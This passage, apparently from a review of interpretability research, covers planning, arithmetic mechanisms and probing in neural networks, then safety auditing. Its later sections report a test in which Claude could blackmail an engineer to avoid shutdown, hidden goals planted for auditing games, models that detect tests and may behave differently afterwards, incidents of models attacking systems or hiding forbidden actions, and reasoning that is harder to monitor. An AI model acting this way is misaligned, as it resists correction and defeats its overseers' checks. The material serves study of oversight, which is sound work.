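How far ahead a model prepares may also depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on two artificial tasks. They compressed the activations from before the model's first output into a single code, then measured the mutual information between that code and the model's state at each later step.

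This information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens when the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, but it did not steadily decline when they had to find a path between two points in a network. On short paths, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they might if the models worked backwards from the goal.

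The researchers also tested whether the models held information about alternative paths, using problems with two correct paths and one decoy that shared no intermediate points. They counted only the problems a model had solved. Models trained to predict the next token held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path they had not chosen as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when paths were long.

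The models therefore keep some information about a correct answer that they don't give. This doesn't mean that they compare the two answers, because a model that first marks every point connected to the goal would also contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The result also doesn't show that the models use this information. Each model learned only one narrow task, so the result may not apply to ordinary writing.

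### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in several models, including Qwen3-32B, but Ma and Rui found that Qwen3-32B does not use the line break. Their measurements agree, since both could change the model's rhyme at the last word before the line break and neither could do so effectively at the line break itself. Maar and colleagues counted a rhyme stored at either position as planning, while Ma and Rui tested whether the rhyme had moved to the line break. A model could plan without moving the rhyme, so the lack of a move is not evidence that the model improvises.

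The disagreement between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen has more to do with methods. Both tested whether the model prepares for the rhyme in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any help had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme. This gave the model another source for the rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Their test is therefore less sensitive, but Maar and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish preparation over the whole line from preparation over the last two words. Deleting the last two, four or six words of the second line, and letting the model finish it without the first, would show how early the preparation begins.

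The choice of feature also affects the result. In one small model, Jacopin found that inserting a different feature for the same rhyme changed the increase in a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability was still only 0.9%. The experiments on Haiku and the open models also used different features, so model size may not be the only reason their results differ.

Together, the studies suggest that models commonly keep the rhyme sound available from the end of the first line and prepare for it over the last few words. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word and shapes a whole line around it comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

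### What is missing from a classical planner

| Part of a classical planner | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| A goal | Good for rhyme sounds and for some planned words |
| Working backwards from the goal | Good over one word; limited over a whole line |
| Several candidates | Some: "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Haiku |
| A transition model | None |
| A value function | None |
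| Backtracking | None |

The strongest hint of search is that Haiku had more than one candidate rhyme. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit", so the second word was a usable alternative. But the model may have activated both words because they fit the sound of "grab it", and then followed whichever was stronger. A search program would work out a line for each word and choose between the lines. Researchers found whole competing routes in the Sokoban network, but in language models they have found only candidate endings.

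## What have networks learned that no earlier design predicted?

Researchers have found unexpected mechanisms either by analyzing a network without a design in mind or by testing a design and seeing that the results fit a different mechanism. Most examples come from arithmetic, because its usual procedures are so familiar that any departure from them is easy to notice.

### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract the limit if the total was too large. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with a limit of 113 and found that it used trigonometry.

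The network represents each number a as an angle wa and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It then combines two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is an angle of 30°, or 1 o'clock.

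The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. But with 113 positions on a circle, a position next to the right answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network separates them by adding the scores from five circles, where w = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. An answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, that answer's total is 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

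Activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased, so Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the weights. They found that five frequencies accounted for nearly everything. When they replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the formulas their account implied, accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing all frequencies except those five improved them. This is some of the best evidence for what procedure a trained network follows, and unlike the work on curve detectors, it covers the whole path from input to answer.

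Knowing the method also let the researchers trace its development during training. The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new ones jumped only after about 10,000 rounds of training, but the five-frequency method had been developing since about round 1,400. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive measures of such progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. A measure based on the programmer's method would not have detected this development.

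### A second method that uses the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a limit of 59. One of them, which had fixed attention weights, also placed numbers on circles, but it averaged the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The researchers call averaging the positions the "pizza" method and adding the angles the "clock" method.

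On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction 15° clockwise from 12. The point halfway between 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, lies in the same direction. The point halfway between 6 and 7, which add up to 1 as well, lies in the opposite direction, and therefore on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre.

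This weakness distinguishes the two methods, because they score an answer differently:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

A pizza network should be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on that distance. Zhong and colleagues found both patterns. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who knew only the clock method might have mistaken 75% for success. A probe for circles would also have succeeded on both networks.

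The clock method must multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which a simple layer can easily compute. This supports Marr's view that the algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as the problem.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza methods are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one the groups share. The researchers predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the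 modulus, the number at which sums wrap around to zero, and confirmed this in several kinds of network. On their account, a very old theorem describes what these networks do, although nobody used it to find the mechanism. The clock and pizza networks still take different steps, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

### How language models add

Attribution graphs produced by Lindsey and colleagues show Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. The graphs show no sign of the method people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer,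 it described carrying the 1.

The same lookup feature for 6 + 9 was active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the model does use the feature to predict the year.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found an even less orderly method in four open models. They used activation patching to find the neurons that mattered most, then plotted each one's activation for every pair of inputs. Most responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a subtraction whose result is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer usually gets the largest total increase. The researchers call this a "bag of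 heuristics". Llama3-8B's accuracy was 95% before they switched off the neurons for one pattern. Doing so lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic. But they defined the types themselves after looking at the plots, and they counted any overlap above 60% as a match. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the models.

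Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started instead from the clock method and looked for it in three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, they replaced the activation for a number with one calculated from the helix. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of restoring the real activation, while one calculated from a polynomial had 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

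This is good evidence that the models use the helix. The evidence that they rotate it, as the clock method requires, is weaker. Much of it is that a helix for a + b fits the later activations, and it could fit even if the models added in another way. The helix also reflects the researchers' expectations, since they included the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10.

The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every 10, and one that responds to a broad range of answers resembles part of a slow wave. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that "the addition circuit" is several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together point to one answer. Haiku's two paths also fit this description.

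### Months that the model adds in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months of the year in a circle, so the clock method suggests that it would instead move halfway round the circle.

When the researchers patched the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114. In 63% of the cases where the model named the wrong month, patching showed that it had the right sum. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circle of months was a misleading clue to this procedure, because it is present where the model reads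 the word "August", but the researchers could not reliably find one where the addition happens until several layers later.

The language model adds first and then reduces the total to a month, which is close to what a programmer would write. That design was therefore roughly right for the language model, which had presumably already learned ordinary addition from its training text, but wrong for a small network trained only on modular addition.

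### What happens to the carry

Other parts of the school method have counterparts in language models. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Suppose a model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and a researcher replaces the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons handle only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps gave exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. This resembles column addition, but the model processes the columns in parallel, and the experiments used only sums without carrying.

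Carrying is awkward for a model that writes the leftmost digit first, because it needs the carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that Qwen3-4B estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so what reaches the hundreds column is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

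The carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the model's estimate of this quantity is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the quantity is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues found that it did. Their other evidence comes largely from maps and probes of the last layer, so the pattern of errors is better established than the mechanism behind it.

However, a transformer can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply, with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that it encoded the carry at those spaces. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one. If so, networks can learn the old design's method but do not need it for ordinary text.

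### The wrong variables in Othello

Othello players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model kept track of the board.

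Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but did much worse on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each Othello disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes that predicted whether each disc was black or white.

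A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. When Black is about to move, "mine" means black, and one turn later it means white, so over a whole game the two cancel out. The model's choice of variables suits its task, because the rules are the same for both players.

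The model also uses this code. The researchers added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to change who owned a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the added direction.

If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they would probably have concluded that the model barely represented the board, a false negative caused by the choice of variables. Their non-linear probe avoided this error because it could do the multiplication itself, but this hid the simple form of the code. Control tasks and untrained networks help expose probes that succeed too easily, but they don't reveal when a probe has failed because the researcher chose the wrong quantity to look for.

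The model represented the variables a programmer would use, but it did not always follow the procedure a programmer would write. A programmer would update the board first and then list the legal moves. Late in the game, the model often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

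### Features missing from the engineers' lists

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Ludwig Schubert and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens at the outline of an object photographed against a blurred background. A classical edge filter detects changes in brightness, so it could miss such a boundary if both sides were equally bright. The researchers found the neurons by looking at what activated them, and would have missed them by searching only for Gabor filters and object parts. They then traced the neurons' inputs to earlier neurons that respond to fine or coarse patterns.

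Chess concepts that have no name are hard to find in a network. Lisa Schut and her colleagues looked for them in AlphaZero by comparing its activations along the lines of play it chose with those along worse alternatives, and searching for directions that separated the two. They kept directions that seemed new relative to human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. All four grandmasters did better on a new set of puzzles than they had on the first.

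Four players are a small sample, and practice alone may have helped them. But the approach avoids a weakness of feature descriptions, because the researchers could test whether someone had learned a concept without putting it into words. The approach can still find only concepts that people are able to learn.

### Looking without a design, but not without theory

Sharkey and colleagues cite modular addition as a reason for reverse engineering, since researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect. The case supports them, but the researchers relied on existing mathematics. The network stores each of its 113 numbers as a list of 128 values. The circles are not visible in those lists, but researchers found them with the Fourier transform, a tool from the early nineteenth century that engineers had long used to analyse sound. The name "high-low frequency detector" also borrows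 from Fourier theory.

Using the Fourier transform requires far fewer assumptions than a hand-built pipeline does. It supplies a set of possible patterns but doesn't specify which frequencies will appear or what the network does with them. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums for every period from 1 to 150, and the probes could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For the questions about months, the researchers also needed a more specific guess, so their patching experiments tested whether the model held the sum 14, a quantity they took from ordinary arithmetic.

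A method discovered in one trained network can also become a hypothesis about others. The clock method, which surprised researchers in 2023, led Kantamneni and Tegmark to the helix two years later. But anyone who assumed from it that language models add months by rotation would have been wrong.

The known surprises are probably not a fair sample of what networks learn. Researchers could recognise rotations, remainders and ranges because mathematicians already had names for them. Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern in the neurons they could not classify, but a mechanism that no existing theory describes might also seem to have no clear pattern.

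## What does this mean for interpreting the most capable current models?

Each hand-built pipeline did one job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Engineers never wrote a program that could translate a contract, fix a payroll system and then explain both to a customer, so no old design describes the whole of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Researchers can test whether such a model carries digits when it adds, or picks a rhyme word in advance, but these tests cover only a small part of what it does.

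Most detailed explanations also come from small models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published analyses of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. Five concern versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with under half a billion parameters. The sixth explains how LLaMA-7B uses 64 attention heads to complete sentences such as "Box C contains the". Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

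Interpretability teams at two leading developers have narrowed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks down completely and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A team that studies only part of a model has to decide what to look for, so its initial hypotheses matter more.

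### An agent with beliefs, goals and a planner

The borrowed design with the most at stake for safety is the classical agent, which has separate beliefs, goals and a planner. In its simplest form, the planner chooses

action = argmax Σ P(s|a) · U(s)

where P(s|a) is the agent's belief about how likely action a is to lead to situation s, and U(s) is how well that situation satisfies its goal. Because an engineer writes P and U separately, replacing U gives an agent that pursues a different goal with the same knowledge and the same planner.

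In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a system of this kind, the mesa-optimiser, which searches through options and scores them against an objective it represents explicitly. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using the design to make models safe, under the slogan "retarget the search". If a model contains a general search process and researchers can find where it stores the target, they could replace that target with one that people have chosen, without needing to understand the rest of the model.

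Besides something like a goal, the proposal requires a search that is separate from its target and works with other targets, and a model that can represent what people actually want. The Sokoban network plans but keeps no separate score for route length, which shows that training can produce a planner whose parts are not all separate. In language models, the studies of rhyme found goals for a line of verse but no value function.

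An interchange intervention could test the design, for example in a model that books trains. In the base prompt, the customer wants the cheapest train, the 8:00 is cheapest and the 9:00 is fastest. In the source prompt, the customer wants the fastest train, the 10:00 is cheapest and the 11:00 is fastest. All four trains are available in both prompts. A researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold the goal in the source run and copies them into the base run.

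| What the copied activations hold | Train the model books |
|---|---|
| The goal alone, as the agent design predicts | 9:00 |
| The facts about the trains | 10:00 |
| The choice of train, or the goal and the facts together | 11:00 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 8:00 |

If the model booked the 9:00, that would be good evidence that it stores the customer's goal separately and combines it with what it knows. But the worry about mesa-optimisers is that training has left a goal in the model itself, such as favouring a railway company called Redline whatever the customer wants. That goal would be the same in both runs, so copying activations between them would not reveal it.

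### What a failed search would show

If researchers searched a frontier model for a planner and a stored goal and found neither, they would have nothing to retarget, but only weak evidence that the model was safe. The parts could be there in a form that the tools miss, as the Othello board was when researchers probed for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". The model could also do harm without a planner or a stored goal. If thousands of separate habits all led it to book Redline trains, customers would lose as much money as if it had an explicit goal to book them.

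Some of the parts may also lie outside the network. A model working on a long task can write a plan in its notes and reread it an hour later, so the text may contain a plan that the activations never hold all at once. The plan would then be easy to find, as long as the model writes it down. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

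A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there when the same search often succeeds in cases where there is something to find. Researchers estimate that success rate with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden motivation and an auditor tries to discover it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had no access to the training data that created the motivation. It identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, the tools that translated the "rabbit" activation into words, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

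The improvement is large, but a method that fails in at least 85% of attempts can't rule much out. Consider a model that is as likely as not to have a hidden goal, and an audit that finds such goals 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one failed audit, the probability of a hidden goal is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.46

so it has fallen only from 50% to 46%. An audit that succeeded 95% of the time would lower it to about 5%. These sums treat the game as typical, which is generous, because the researchers had planted the motivation by design and an accidental one might be harder or easier to find.

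Even if researchers found the parts of a hand-built design in a language model and rewrote its goal, the model's other processes might override the new goal. In the chess network Leela, later layers override winning moves that look-ahead has found.

### Tools that start without a design

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of stages, but they rely on a theory called superposition. According to this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, so researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them. In a well-known example, one neuron in a vision network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

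Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread such examples. Cammarata's team once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After later improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. On this view, much of the apparent disorder came from flaws in one old network and from weak tools. The argument is still a working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is a person's judgement, which can be wrong, as it was for neuron 221 in BERT.

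Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests of neuron descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American places" would often be enough to identify text that activates a neuron for Colorado.

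Two other tests are more demanding because each used the description to make a prediction that could have been wrong. In the first, researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage in cases where the neuron was strongly active. In the second, models could use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

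Natural language autoencoders bring in expectations in another way, because a language model writes their descriptions. The training rewards a description if a second model can rebuild the original activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although they found that the descriptions did become more informative. A false phrase can survive if it helps the second model rebuild the activation. For example, one description wrongly included "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text.

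False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than false claims about the text, which anyone can check. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description of an activation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This sounds like an agent's belief, partly because the model that wrote it had learned from people's accounts of their own thoughts. The activation might represent a belief about being in a test, or it might represent only that the passage resembles other artificial scenarios and have no effect on what Claude does.

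Comparing the tool's descriptions across many conversations is more informative than reading a single sentence. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a public coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The tool is evidently detecting something that differs between tests and normal use, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Anthropic itself looks for themes across descriptions and seeks confirmation from independent methods.

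Lindsey gives a similar assessment. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The central question in these investigations is often what the model was "thinking", or which factors in its situation led to the decision.

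### When AI systems propose the explanations

Having an AI system do the research could remove a human researcher's expectations, or it could replace them with expectations the system learned from human researchers. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of the six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, tested them with experiments such as activation patching, and revised them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched.

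The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass. One reason is that Claude had learned the published findings about the circuit in training. This circuit lets a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about it without giving it any experiments, Claude could list the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and say what each one did. Claude had not mentioned knowing the findings during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original terms.

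To find out whether the experiments mattered at all, the researchers gradually replaced the real results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little until α rose above 0.7, then dropped substantially, so Claude can't have been relying on recitation of the paper alone. At lower values, the researchers can't tell whether it was relying on memory or could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

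The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and in a check on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would have penalized it for reporting this discrepancy.

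Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so the size of the change serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, a is its average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is

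(b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, the score is 0.2 when a = 0.20 and b = 0.25. A good grouping has a high average score, and a negative average means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
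| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent always beat random grouping, and on three tasks its best run beat the published groups. It did worst relative to the human researchers on the task with the largest model and the largest circuit. One task can't establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to assume that success on GPT-2 will carry over to frontier models. The measure also tests only which heads belong together, not whether the description of what they do is right.

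Memorisation is also a problem for design hypotheses, because an AI system trained on descriptions of classical parsers, search programs and published circuits will tend to suggest them when it analyses a new network. Several such systems might agree because they were trained on the same papers, so their agreement would not be independent evidence.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

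An explanation should help someone predict behaviour they have not yet seen. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations).

They first needed behaviours with known causes. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to realistic prompts, then edited each prompt in 5–15 ways and measured how the responses changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the mistake.

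The researchers turned these results into claims such as "renaming the inputs would change the answer". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the conversation and the claim, and in the others it could also call one of the tools up to five times.

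None of the tools improved predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after an AI system spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools changed individual predictions, but made them worse about as much as they improved them.

This is likely because the tools can show that information is present without showing how the model uses it. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor therefore had to guess at the connection, which it could already do from the conversation.

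The tools may still be useful despite this result. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment itself. The same kinds of tools have also helped auditors find motivations that researchers had planted, perhaps because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. But given the result, investigators of a real incident who want to know which part of the situation led a model to act should check whether a capable model could have given the same answer from the transcript alone.

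### A procedure for testing a design

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for testing any design on a frontier model. In the case of the booking assistant that keeps choosing Redline trains, an investigator reads its activations, finds a description that mentions loyalty to Redline, and concludes that the assistant has a hidden goal.

The first step is to write down rival designs, and what each predicts, before running the experiments meant to decide between them. The assistant might have the goal of helping the company. It might be trying to serve the customer and believe that Redline's trains are punctual. Or it might have a habit tied to the name "Redline", which appeared often in its training text.

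| New situation | Goal of helping Redline | Belief that its trains are punctual | Habit attached to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes a new name and runs the same trains | Still favours them | Still favours them | Stops |
| Reliable figures show that its trains are often late | Still favours them | Stops | Still favours them |

The second step is to run every tool where it should find nothing, such as on an untrained network. The investigator should also ask a model to explain the bookings from the transcripts alone. If an AI system is doing the research, the investigator should ask it for its answer before it sees any results.

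Next, the investigator suppresses the supposed goal. This should make the assistant choose the train that best suits the customer, while suppressing random directions of the same size should not.

The fourth step is to test the explanation on the new situations in the table, which the investigator did not use to develop it. Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this step tests all three if other researchers repeat it with new prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a prediction may fail because researchers described a component wrongly or because they divided up the network wrongly. Renaming the component would fix only the first problem.

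Finally, the investigator reports the bookings the design predicted wrongly, the interventions that had no effect, and the cases left out of the analysis. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, excluded unstable behaviours, such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit. They also published the results with those cases included, and the conclusions were the same.

### Whether this costs too much

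The obvious objection is that nobody can do all this for a frontier model. A natural language autoencoder requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model and produces hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. An untrained control would require training the tool again on a network of the same size with random weights. The developer might release another model before researchers finished.

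But some steps cost much less than others, and researchers can do those first. One of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, including all its edited prompts, cost about $1–2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and cheaper models completed successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. If the assistant drops Redline as soon as the company changes its name, the hidden-goal explanation has failed its test, and researchers don't need to look for the goal in the activations. They can keep the expensive steps for explanations that pass the cheaper tests and affect a decision, such as whether to release a model. They can also run the untrained control on a smaller model first, to learn whether the tool easily produces misleading results.

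This answers the objection for most claims about behaviour, but less well for claims about a model that can detect when it is being tested. Such a model could behave as the safest design predicts in every easy experiment and differently afterwards. The case for the extra effort of intervening on activations is strongest for these models, but the tools now available for this are ones that their developers advise against relying on alone.
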